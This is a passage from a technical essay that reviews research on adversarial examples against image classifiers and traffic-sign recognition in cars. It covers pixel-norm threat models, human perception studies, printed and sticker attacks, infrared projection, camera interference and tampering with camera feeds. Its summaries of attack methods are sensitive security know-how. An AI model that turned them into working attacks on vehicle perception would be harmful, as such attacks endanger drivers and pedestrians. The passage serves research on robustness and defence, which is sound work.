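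The L∞ norm also ignores how many values change. In the cat image, people noticed a change to a small central rectangle at a median of 35 steps and a change to a much larger central square at a median of 12. If people judged by the L∞ norm, the two medians would be the same. The formula gives the following values for these medians in other norms.

| Norm | Small rectangle (288 values, 35 steps) | Large square (30,603 values, 12 steps) | Square divided by rectangle |
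|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| 3-norm | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| L∞ | 35 | 12 | 0.34 |

A norm that matched human vision would have a 1 in the last column. L1 and L2 give too much weight to the number of changed values, and L∞ gives it none. Sen and colleagues compared the measures over all their just-noticeable images and found that the 3-norm fit best, though its value still varied a good deal between patterns. For the rectangle and the square alone, a norm with p at about 4.4 would fit exactly. But no value of p fits both the dots and the eyes, because their thresholds differ by a factor of 1.7 while s is the same.

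The thresholds also show that a budget of 8/255 does a poor job of separating visible changes from invisible ones. On the panda, the median participant noticed a change to the large square at 6 steps, which is inside the budget. On the cat, the median participant did not see the scattered dots until they reached nearly eight times the budget. The dots are the stronger evidence, because participants were looking for a change and could check the original. Someone who was not looking might have missed the square too.

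The assumption is supposed to hold for every image and every pattern, so a few counterexamples are enough to show that it fails, even though they come from only three photographs and the simple patterns are not attacks.

People's judgments are consistent enough that a better measure is possible in principle. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) showed 20 people altered versions of German road signs and CIFAR-10 photographs and asked them to pick the five closest to each original. On average, a participant's five choices differed from the group's by 0.73 of a choice, while a ranking by the L1 norm did modestly worse, differing by 1.18. The paper also shows a stop sign that an average change of only 4% made visibly fuzzy.

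### Structural similarity and learned distances

An obvious repair is to keep the ball but measure distance in a way that follows human vision. Structural similarity was an early candidate, but Sharif and colleagues found it inadequate. It scored two pictures of different animals at 0.89, where 1 means identical, but scored one of those pictures and a noisy copy at only 0.77. A picture of a horse and a slightly rotated copy scored 0.36. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, structural similarity also gave different values to images that people found equally hard to tell from the original.

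Combining similarity measures does not automatically help. If an attacker's image must satisfy two conditions, and images can look alike without meeting one of them, the combined test still excludes some images that look alike. If the image only has to satisfy one of the two, and neither guarantees similarity, the test still admits some images that look different.

Some evidence favours the L2 norm. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues had 18 people rate 360 adversarial images, each shown next to its original, on a scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The L2 norm correlated with the ratings at 0.914, close to structural similarity at 0.936. The best measure, which engineers had designed to assess image quality, reached 0.977. The L∞ norm, which is used for the main ImageNet ranking on RobustBench,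 did worst of the 18 measures tested, at 0.517.

The attacks ranged from invisible to glaring, so a measure could score well just by separating faint changes from obvious ones. Still, for noise-like attacks spread over a whole photograph, a larger L2 norm usually means a more visible change. None of the six attacks in the study resembled a sticker.

The most successful repair so far is LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network as a stand-in for human vision. It feeds two images to a network that classifies photographs and computes how far apart the network's internal values are. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested LPIPS by showing people two images in turn, for one second each, and asking whether they were the same. The images came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of pairs that people called different correlated at 0.94 with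 the average LPIPS distance.

Training on attacks within an LPIPS limit also made classifiers harder to fool. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how often a classifier stayed correct under all of five other attacks, including recolouring and small distortions of shape. A network trained this way did so on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for one trained on L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on L∞ attacks, even though the L2 and L∞ networks had each trained on one of the five attacks. This supports the view that the choice of measure was part of the problem.

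The correlation of 0.94 compares averages for whole groups of attacks, so it shows that LPIPS can rank kinds of attack by visibility. It doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether a person will notice a particular image. Attackers can also search for images on which LPIPS and human vision disagree. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks with the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, and people called 9% of the image pairs different for one and 27% for the other. The more visible attack also cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet classifier to 2.4%.

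Sen and colleagues had found a larger disagreement with a simpler distance, computed from only the last hidden layer of one network. On the macaw, PGD's changes were just noticeable at a median distance of 13.6, and scattered red dots at 1.8. PGD searches for changes that have a large effect on a network, so a distance computed inside a network may well overstate how visible those changes are. LPIPS combines several layers, which may reduce this error.

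Even a perfect version of LPIPS would measure distance from a clean original. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude patches, which work like stickers, from their threat model because people may see them. An attacker can use a visible sticker on a road sign as long as drivers still read the sign correctly, so a better model of what people can see does not provide the limit that a threat model for physical attacks needs.

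### One budget, several answers

How often people notice a change of a given size depends heavily on their task. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, participants called 39% of pairs different at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and called 4.1% of identical pairs different. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), people spotted over 80% of altered images at the same budget. At 4/255, participants called 11% of pairs different in the first experiment and spotted a majority of altered images in the second.

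Redgrave and Czajka's 330 participants judged bird photographs one at a time, without the original for comparison, which should have made the task harder. But they had first seen examples of clean and altered images, so they knew what to look for. Each person also saw ten photographs, each in one clean and four altered versions, so an attentive participant could compare versions from memory. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people each image for only a second. The attacks and photographs also differed between the two experiments, so the gap between 39% and 80% has several possible causes.

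The election-security experts judged a perturbation of 16/255 imperceptible, even though most of the people looking at birds had easily noticed one of 8/255. A budget from one of these studies therefore can't be applied to another kind of picture, let alone to a road sign.

Whether people notice a patch depends more on how it was made than on the fact that it covers only part of the image. *IAP* (2025) reports a test in which 28 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom already knew about adversarial examples, compared clean and patched images side by side. They picked out the patched image in 94.5% of pairs for one method and 4.2% for another. The 4.2% is strikingly low for a patch, given the observers' expertise and their access to the original image.

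### Noticing, suspecting and misreading

A driver can notice that a sign looks unusual without suspecting that someone has tampered with it, and can suspect tampering and still read the sign correctly. Most drivers have seen stop signs with graffiti, stickers or rust, and they notice the damage and stop without suspecting anything. Sen and colleagues measured the point at which people notice a change, and Sharif and colleagues measured misreading. Neither experiment studied suspicion, which matters most to an attacker who wants an altered sign to stay up.

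Redgrave and Czajka argue that perturbations of 8/255 are too noticeable to people to count as truly successful attacks. Their argument is reasonable when a person inspects the images before a model uses them, but it does not apply to a road sign, because someone who notices the change may have no reason to report it.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a method for testing attacks that have no norm limit, comes somewhat closer to measuring suspicion. Participants rate both real photographs and adversarial images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", which they can do without seeing the originals. But people who have been told to look for modified images are more alert than people driving to work.

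A study of road signs separates suspicion from misreading more clearly. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 121 people judged whether the generated objects passed for real signs and whether the images were likely to appear in daily life. The researchers chose the second question to avoid suggesting an attack. The new objects passed for signs no more often than those from an older method that optimises individual pixels, but 41% of participants thought the new objects likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12% for the older ones.

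So two objects can be equally hard to mistake for a sign but differ widely in how ordinary they look. More than half of the participants thought even the better method's objects were unlikely. They may not have suspected an attack, though, since people may take a strange roadside object for art or advertising.

The same researchers asked another 100 people to identify generated stop signs that lacked one of the usual features. Without the lettering, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of the images, while the software reported one in 82%. Without the octagonal shape, the figures were 35% for people and 62% for the software. People relied most on the word, while the software relied more on shape and colour. A pixel norm gives a changed pixel the same weight in the lettering as in the red background, much as it did with the cat's eyes and the scattered dots. A small change to the lettering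 might therefore stop drivers from reading the sign without affecting the software, and a larger change elsewhere might affect the software while drivers could still read the sign.

None of these experiments put people in a driver's position. At 50 km/h a car covers 30 metres in just over two seconds, and the driver spends part of that time watching the road. Most drivers also have only a general idea of what the sign should look like. Both make a change harder for drivers to notice than for participants who could flip back to the original. Haste could also make an altered sign easier to misread, which would limit what an attacker can do without affecting human drivers. But a commuter who passes the sign every day may remember how it looked last week, so how strange an altered sign can look without being noticed depends partly on who drives past it before the target does.

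## What a camera loses and what it passes on

A pattern that an attacker designs for a road sign passes through a printer, daylight, a lens, a sensor and the software that prepares each frame before it reaches a car's vision model. These steps remove much of a faint pattern but let through a shadow or a tilt that changes the pixel values by many times the usual budget. The norm ball, which is the set of images within that budget, therefore includes images that a roadside attacker can hardly produce and excludes images that occur on every drive.

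### From the sign to the pixel values

Suppose an attacker designs a pattern that raises or lowers every value in a picture of a stop sign by 8 levels, the common budget of 8/255, and prints the altered picture at full size. Printers imitate shades with tiny dots of a few inks, so they reproduce a difference of 8 levels only roughly. The ballot study *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* measured how much patterns made under an L∞ budget of 16/255 differed from the intended ones after printing and scanning. The root-mean-square difference was 0.062 on a 0-to-1 scale, about as large as the biggest change the attack could make to any value (16/255, or 0.063).

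Light scales the pattern along with the rest of the sign. If shade halves the brightness the camera records, a change of 8 levels becomes 4. The lens blurs neighbouring points together, so adjacent raised and lowered values tend to cancel. Distance has a similar effect because the same pattern covers fewer pixels. If the attacker drew it on a grid of 224 by 224 cells and the sign covers only 28 by 28 pixels in the frame, each pixel averages 64 cells. The average of 64 random changes of plus or minus 8 is typically about 1 level (8/√64), the smallest difference an 8-bit file can store.

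The sensor then adds random errors, which differ from frame to frame. Software shrinks the frame to the size the model accepts, which averages neighbouring values again. It may also compress the result. JPEG, the usual compression format for photographs, saves space largely by rounding off fine detail, so it can erase a faint, fine pattern. A broad patch of colour survives blurring, shrinking and compression much better, because it shifts neighbouring values by about the same amount and averaging preserves that shift.

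Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured some of these effects separately in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They altered 1,000 photographs by up to 16 levels per value, then processed the altered images and counted how many of the images that had fooled a classifier no longer did. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful attacks for two methods and fewer than 20% for another. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% for methods that build up a perturbation in many small steps.

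### Printed pictures and scanned ballots

In their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier. They compared three attacks. The fast method is the one-step attack from 2014. The basic iterative method takes many small steps and works much like PGD. The least-likely-class method also takes many steps, but aims for the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With a budget of 8/255 and 102 pictures per test, the classifier's accuracy was as follows.

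| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of clean prints | Successful attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30.4% | 49.0% | 70.6% | 33.3% |
| Basic iterative | 26.5% | 51.0% | 72.5% | 52.1% |
| Least likely class | 0.0% | 69.6% | 76.5% | 86.3% |

The least-likely-class attack, which takes many steps, fooled the classifier on every digital file but had little effect after the images were printed and photographed, while the crude one-step attack kept much of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks rely on subtle combinations of changes, which printing and photography disturb. Benchmarks for norm robustness use many-step attacks because they are the most effective on digital files, so a low score may come largely from perturbations that would not work after printing and photography.

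Many small changes still survived being printed and photographed, even though the researchers had done nothing to make them more durable. In another test, they used only pictures on which the attack had already produced a confident mistake, as a real attacker might. With the fast method and a budget of 16/255, accuracy on photographs of those prints was 5.1%, compared with 81.8% for the clean prints. The conditions favored the attacker, with normal indoor light, a camera pointed almost straight at the page, and printed markers that let software straighten each picture before classification.

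An attacker can also plan for the printer and camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Printing destroyed the patterns from ordinary one-step and PGD attacks. The researchers then changed the attacks to compute the loss from the classifier's outputs on the photographs, and accuracy fell to zero in many cases. A camera can therefore pass on a change this small. But the result depends on a particular printer and a phone held near the page, and someone who alters a road sign controls neither the car's camera nor its position.

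Scanning a ballot is easier still, because the scanner fixes the light and the distance. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* compared norms before and after printing. For each norm, it used the largest perturbation that its panel of experts had judged imperceptible. Four classifiers distinguished blank voting bubbles from filled ones. The table gives their accuracy on the altered files and on the scans.

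| Classifier | L∞ attack | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 94.6% | 50.0% → 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 98.9% | 0% → 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.8% → 50.3% | 49.9% → 50.1% |
| Linear SVM | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% | 50.0% → 60.3% |

An accuracy near 50% often meant that the classifier misread all the blank bubbles and none of the filled ones. Two networks that misclassified every file under the L∞ attack made no mistakes on the scans, while the other two classifiers stayed almost as vulnerable as they were on files. L2 and L∞ attacks were strongest on files, but on paper the L1 attack was strongest against three of the four classifiers. Patterns from an L0 attack had the smallest printing error but no effect on paper, so printing accuracy did not explain which attacks worked. A program that removed scanning noise before classification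 may account for part of the recovery.

These attackers had full access to the classifier. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested attackers who could only send it images and read its answers, and most of their attacks lost more of their effect when printed. Under one such L∞ attack, CaiT's accuracy was 50.0% on files and 89.6% on scans, a rise of nearly 40 points, compared with 4 points for the attacker with full access. An L1 attack developed on a stand-in model did more damage on paper than on files to six of the eight classifiers. For the printed tests, however, the researchers had trained the stand-in on scans, which may have made the attack more effective on paper.

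### Driving towards a stop sign

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that altered signs are a minor threat because a moving car sees a sign from changing distances and angles. A perturbation might work from one spot, but the car would read the sign correctly in most other frames, and its software could take a majority vote. To favor the attacker, they used a perturbation budget of 51/255, more than six times the common one.

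They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they took to match viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away. A detector (a model that locates and names objects in a scene) found signs altered by a many-step attack 45% as often as clean ones at the shorter distance and 96% as often at the longer one. They also fixed larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made mistakes. In one run it misclassified an altered sign as a sports ball for two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

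The rise from 45% to 96% is weaker evidence than it looks. The detector found the altered signs in 29% of photographs at the shorter distance and 27% at the longer one, so the rise came from its detection of clean signs, which fell from 65% to 28%. Distance may have washed out the perturbation, or the detector may have been too poor at 1.5 metres for any attack to make it worse. Another attack, which the researchers had designed against a sign classifier, became more effective with distance. The detector found those signs 70% as often as clean ones at the shorter distance and 23% as often at the longer one. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's coarser pattern. They ended by asking whether anyone could build an example that works from most viewpoints.

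Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered that question the same month. An ordinary attack looks for a perturbation that fools the model on one image. Their method draws many random views of the altered object at each step, with different distances, angles and lighting, and adjusts the perturbation to raise the average probability of the wrong label:

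maximise the average over views t of [log P(wrong label | t(x′)) − λ × distance(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original picture or surface, x′ is the altered one, and t(x′) is what the model receives from a particular view. The second term penalises visible change, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is measured in the rendered view, in a colour space that roughly matches human vision. It has no fixed upper limit.

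In simulation, a classifier gave 1,000 altered pictures the attacker's chosen label in an average of 96.4% of random views. In photographs of 3D-printed adversarial objects, a classifier labelled a turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 images and a turtle in only 2, and it labelled a baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. These results refute the idea that changes in viewpoint protect a model, at least for classifiers and objects photographed one at a time.

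The norm ball still fails as a threat model, because robustness to more views usually requires a larger perturbation. The simulated 3D objects needed an average change per pixel about a hundred times that of the flat pictures. Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four researchers who had seen no need to worry, came to a similar view within months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they optimised a stop sign over frames from 12 videos. A tiny change was enough to hide the sign in one image, but a pattern that worked throughout a video had to alter the sign heavily, even when they penalised the L2 distance from a normal sign. They printed three such patterns and drove past them. All three had worked reliably when added to videos digitally, but on the road the two milder ones fooled the detector only occasionally, while the most extreme was more effective. Both sides thus agreed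 that an attacker can defeat a moving camera, but that this generally takes a change people can easily see.

### Turned, shifted and dimmed images

Many changes that no attacker designed also far exceed the budget. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the classifier as correct only if it got every version right.

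| Classifier | Unchanged images | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Adversarial training in the L∞ norm made the digit classifier much worse at this test. On CIFAR-10, it raised worst-case accuracy by three points but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by twelve. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely unrelated.

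The usual test method, a search that follows the gradient as PGD does, also made the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier look far safer than it was. The classifier kept 62.7% accuracy under that search, but only 20.1% under ten random tries per image and 2.8% under a search of every combination.

Most road signs tilt less than 30 degrees, so the worst-case column overstates the danger to a car. But a single random change from the same range still lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 32 points. Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet by training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts and taking a vote over the model's predictions for several versions of each image. Other researchers have since built certificates for rotation itself.

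Sharif and colleagues measured two of the CIFAR-10 images that a network misclassified after they were rotated and shifted. The network classified a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck, though both images still look like the originals.

| Norm | At least | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3,010 | 3,072 |
| L2 | 15.83 | 55.43 |
| L∞ | 0.87 | 1 |

The L∞ distance is at least 27 times a budget of 8/255 because some values jump from dark to light when an edge moves by one pixel.

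Dimming is an even plainer case. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels in which every value is a mid-grey 0.5. Dimming it by 20% lowers each of the 3,072 values to 0.4. The L∞ norm of the change is 0.1, about three times 8/255, and the L2 norm is:

√(3,072 × 0.1²) ≈ 5.5

In an image of this size, a perturbation within the 8/255 budget has an L2 norm of at most about 1.7. The light could fall by only 6% on the grey image, or 3% on a white one, before the change exceeded that budget.

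Enlarging the ball would not solve the problem. A ball large enough to include a slightly darker photograph, at an L2 distance of 5.5, would nearly reach the distance of 6 at which Sharif and colleagues produced pictures that people labelled correctly only 57% of the time. A large norm also does not make a change dangerous. A classifier may still label the darker photograph correctly, but a certificate for 8/255 does not guarantee that it will.

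Cameras adjust their exposure, which corrects for some changes in overall daylight. They cannot correct for a shadow that covers half a sign, because brightening the shaded half would make the sunlit half too bright. If the white lettering measures 0.9 in the sun and 0.45 in the shade, the shadow changes it by 0.45, more than 14 times the budget. Drivers are used to shadows like this, so an attacker could use one without arousing suspicion.

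Projected light can change the image just as much. The SLAP attack used a projector to alter the appearance of a whole sign without touching it. An attacker can also aim at the camera instead of the sign. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, by Liao, Yan and colleagues, lists earlier experiments in which a strong light temporarily blinded a camera and a laser changed the colour of a traffic light in the image. A blinded camera records bright white where the scene was dark, which is about the largest change possible under the L∞ norm.

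### Attackers who reach the image data

Some attackers do alter pixel values. In their review of the same field, Liao and colleagues describe electromagnetic interference with the circuits that carry a camera's image. The interference makes the system lose rows of the image, and the software misreads colours when it reassembles the rest, leaving coloured strips across the frame. Earlier researchers had shown that a credit-card-sized device placed close to the camera can do this while the car is running.

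Liao and colleagues simulated the strips on 10,000 driving photographs. They scored three driving models on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses objects or reports false ones. In clear weather, the best of the three scored 0.796 without an attack, 0.696 with one to six strips and 0.291 with 13 to 20. Its score for marking out the drivable road fell less, from 0.914 to 0.791. The researchers had checked the simulation against 300 images from real interference and found no significant difference in the damage to a range of detectors. This supports the simulation but does not prove that it is equivalent to real interference.

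This attacker changes pixel values but cannot choose them individually. In the simulation, a red value inside a strip takes on a neighbouring green value. On a stop sign, where red might be perhaps 200 and green 30, the red value changes by 170 levels, about 21 times the budget of 8. On grey asphalt, where the three colours are nearly equal, the same interference changes almost nothing. The norm of the perturbation therefore depends mostly on what is in front of the car, and the attacker has no obvious way to keep it within the budget.

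The norm ball most closely describes an attacker who can write to the camera's data stream. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists 50 well-known digital attacks and the norm each one uses. It marks only two as physical attacks: the basic iterative method from the printing experiment and the optimisation over many views that produced the turtle. The others assume direct control over the image data. An attacker might gain that control by planting malicious software on the car's computer, tampering with the camera's connection or intercepting images on their way to a remote server.

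An attacker who can edit the camera feed directly doesn't have to contend with printing, light or lenses, so a model error anywhere in the norm ball is a real weakness. But the same attacker can also produce any image outside the ball. Nobody in an ordinary car watches the camera feed, so the attacker could paint out the stop sign or replay a recording of an empty road. If the same access extends to the steering or the brakes, the attacker may not need to deceive the model at all.

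An attacker has a few reasons to keep a change small. Investigators may study the recorded video after a crash, and a missing sign would reveal the attack, while a faint perturbation might pass for noise. Some driverless services have remote staff who can look through a car's cameras. Software could compare successive frames and raise an alarm when an object vanishes. But none of these reasons fixes a value of ε. Neither the investigator nor the software has a clean copy of the frame, so the altered video only has to look like something the camera could have recorded. A slightly darker picture, or one in which the sign sits a few pixels to the left, would meet that test and still fall well outside the ε-ball.

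Manufacturers also have a more direct defence against an attacker who alters frames between the camera and the computer. If the camera signs its data cryptographically and the computer checks the signature, the computer can reject any frame altered in transit, whether the change was 2 levels or 200. This does not prevent interference inside the camera before signing, or detect changes to a physical sign, because the camera records and authenticates the altered sign as usual.

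## A sticker on a stop sign, measured in pixel norms

The best-known altered road sign is an American stop sign with a few black and white rectangles stuck to it, which a classifier read as a speed limit of 45. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed the stickers to resemble graffiti so that drivers would notice them without finding them suspicious. The stickers are a very large change when measured in pixel norms, and its size depends partly on the image's resolution.

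### Fifteen positions and a moving car

Eykholt and colleagues trained two sign classifiers, one on 17 common American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs swapped in. They had full access to both classifiers when they designed three alterations to a stop sign. One was a printed stop sign with faint changes across its whole face. The other two were sets of stickers on a real stop sign, one spelling LOVE and HATE and the other made of plain rectangles.

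They photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the label they had chosen in advance and read a clean sign correctly from the same position. For the moving test, they fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove past it at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

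| Alteration | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sign with faint changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| LOVE and HATE stickers | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Rectangles | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Rectangles | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The American classifier labeled the clean sign correctly in every sampled frame of the drive. It gave the same wrong label to more than four in five frames of the altered sign, so the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed would not have helped.

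The researchers cropped each image by hand to match the framing the attack was designed for, an advantage an attacker would not have on a real road. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the rectangles produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The rectangles still produced some wrong label 90% of the time on the American classifier and 100% on the German one.

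Detectors were at first harder to fool than classifiers. Lu and colleagues tested them on data that Eykholt's team had shared, and published the result in a reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their method fooled a detector soon afterwards.

Their method uses a pixel norm only as a penalty that discourages large changes, and sets no upper limit on the norm. The attacker must instead stay on the surface of the sign, use colours a printer can produce and make the changes look like vandalism.

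### What newer attacks changed

Stickers designed for the old classifiers still work on newer ones, though less well. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested four newer networks on German sign images with stickers optimised against the older German-sign classifier. Accuracy fell from 96–99% on clean images to 50–67% with the stickers. They also put stickers of this type on a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it at four distances. The newer networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after training guided by written descriptions of the signs.

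*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the sticker around the sign's rim instead, where it leaves the central symbol untouched and drivers are less likely to look. Printed on A4 paper and photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, the altered signs fooled the classifier they were made for 78.3% of the time and three other classifiers between 43% and 52% of the time.

Infrared attacks avoid visible changes by using near-infrared light, which many car cameras record but people cannot see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected infrared patterns onto signs and reached success rates of up to 100%, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used a rotating infrared display that an attacker can switch on for one particular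 car. They tested it on 12 models at up to 20 metres. The display suits dusk and night. Neither attack works on a camera with an infrared filter.

Zimmer and colleagues describe the pixel norm as a measure of how imperceptible a digital change is. But in their own attack, the camera records a strong shift in colour while the driver sees an ordinary sign, so the norm doesn't measure what the driver would notice.

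Some attacks use no real sign, so they have no clean original to measure from. The printed logos and graffiti in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* passed for signs in 83.3% of physical tests on average, and also worked on production cars. In *Dynamic Deception*, pedestrians wear the patterns and can end the attack by walking apart.

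### One sticker at two resolutions

Yan and Yin define adversarial examples by a norm ball, even in their survey of automated driving. The stop sign example shows how that definition applies to a sticker.

Take a sticker that covers 5% of a colour image and changes every value beneath it by 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Both figures are illustrative. The L∞ norm is 0.5, sixteen times the common budget of 8/255. The L2 norm depends on how many values the sticker covers:

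L2 = 0.5 × √(3 × 0.05 × height × width)

| | 32 by 32 pixels | 224 by 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels under the sticker | 51 | 2,509 |
| L∞ norm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 norm | 6.2 | 43.4 |

The L2 norm is seven times larger in the second column because the image is seven times as wide. The sticker and the sign are the same, and the attacker does not control the resolution. Suppose a safety standard required cars to withstand any change with an L2 norm of up to 10. This sticker would fall within that limit for a car that reads signs at 32 by 32 pixels and far outside it for one that reads them at 224 by 224. An L2 budget therefore depends on the image format as well as the attack, so it cannot describe the attacker alone.

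The same effect appears with real sign images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) assumes a square sticker covering 2.4% of the image. The sticker measures 5 by 5 pixels for the paper's smaller network and 20 by 20 for its larger one, which takes 128 by 128 images. If the sticker changed every value in that square by 0.5, the L2 norm of the change would be 4.3 for the smaller network and 17.3 for the larger.

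The sticker's L2 norm can even change during a single drive. As a car approaches the sign from 250 feet to 25 feet away, the sticker becomes ten times as wide in the uncropped frame and covers a hundred times as many pixels, so its norm grows about tenfold. Systems that crop the sign and resize it to a fixed format avoid this growth, but the norm then depends on the format the designer chose.

Dividing the L2 norm by the square root of the number of values corrects for resolution. It gives the root-mean-square change, which is 0.11 for this sticker at either resolution. The L∞ norm needs no such correction. But whether the sticker counts as a large change still depends on the norm. Compared with a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255, the sticker is 16 times as large in L∞ and 3.6 times as large in L2, yet its average change per value is smaller, at 6.4 brightness levels against 8.

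Ji and colleagues found something similar with Chinese road signs. Their rim stickers changed the images by an average of 6.3 levels, while PGD's faint pattern over the whole image changed them by 10.4. The sticker is the smaller attack by that measure, although anyone standing near the sign could see it.

### Why a larger ε does not help

If the sticker lies outside the L∞ ball, enlarging the ball to include it doesn't work. With ε at 0.5, every image's ball contains the same uniform grey image, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. A classifier that assigned the same label throughout the ball around a stop sign, and did likewise for a speed limit sign, would have to label the grey image as both.

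The L2 norm fails less obviously. Consider a 32-by-32 image of a speed limit sign that reads 30. Turning the 3 into an 8 means closing its two open loops, which might change about 20 pixels by 0.8 each. These numbers are also illustrative. With three colour values per pixel, the L2 norm is:

0.8 × √(3 × 20) ≈ 6.2

A pixel-norm ball around an image of a 30 speed limit sign that is just large enough to include the sticker also includes the same sign with the limit changed to 80. A classifier that is robust throughout the ball must therefore classify the 80 sign as 30.

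The actual limit is tighter, because the image halfway between the two signs lies 3.1 from each and the classifier can give it only one label. So no classifier can read both signs correctly and also keep its answer for every change of slightly more than 3.1 to either one. The sticker changes the image by twice that much. Higher resolution does not help, because at 224 by 224 pixels the sticker and the altered digit each cover 49 times as many pixels, and both norms rise to about 43.

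The match between the two norms depends on the figures chosen. A sticker covering 1% of the image, with the same change of 0.5, would have an L2 norm of 2.8 and would fit inside the limit. If changing the digit meant altering 40 pixels, the two signs would be 8.8 apart and the limit would be 4.4, which is still too small for the 5% sticker.

The German images that Saxena and colleagues used give a rough upper bound on the change needed to alter a sign's meaning. They found that a single mask of 9 by 9 pixels can hide the central symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Changing every color value under that mask by 0.8 gives an L2 norm of 12.5. The sticker that MohajerAnsari and colleagues put on a real sign covered about 19% of it. On a 32-by-32 image filled by the sign, changing every color value in that area by 0.5 gives a norm of 12.1. So even with a generous estimate of the change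 needed to alter the meaning, a realistic sticker lies about as far from the clean sign as a sign with another meaning does. This fits the experiment by Sharif and colleagues, in which people often misread small photographs altered by an L2 distance of 6.

### Models that are too stubborn

Most research on adversarial examples is about models that change their answer when they should not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite mistake. In an invariance attack, someone alters an image until people give it a different label, while the model keeps the old one. Changing the 30 to an 80 is an invariance attack if the model still labels it 30.

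The argument applies to any distance that sometimes places an image with a different meaning closer to the original than one with the same meaning. Let ε* be the distance from the original to the nearest image with a different meaning. Any choice of robustness radius then exposes the model to one of two mistakes. If the model is robust only up to ε*, it may still misclassify some images beyond ε* whose meaning has not changed. If it is robust beyond ε*, it must misclassify the nearest image whose meaning has changed.

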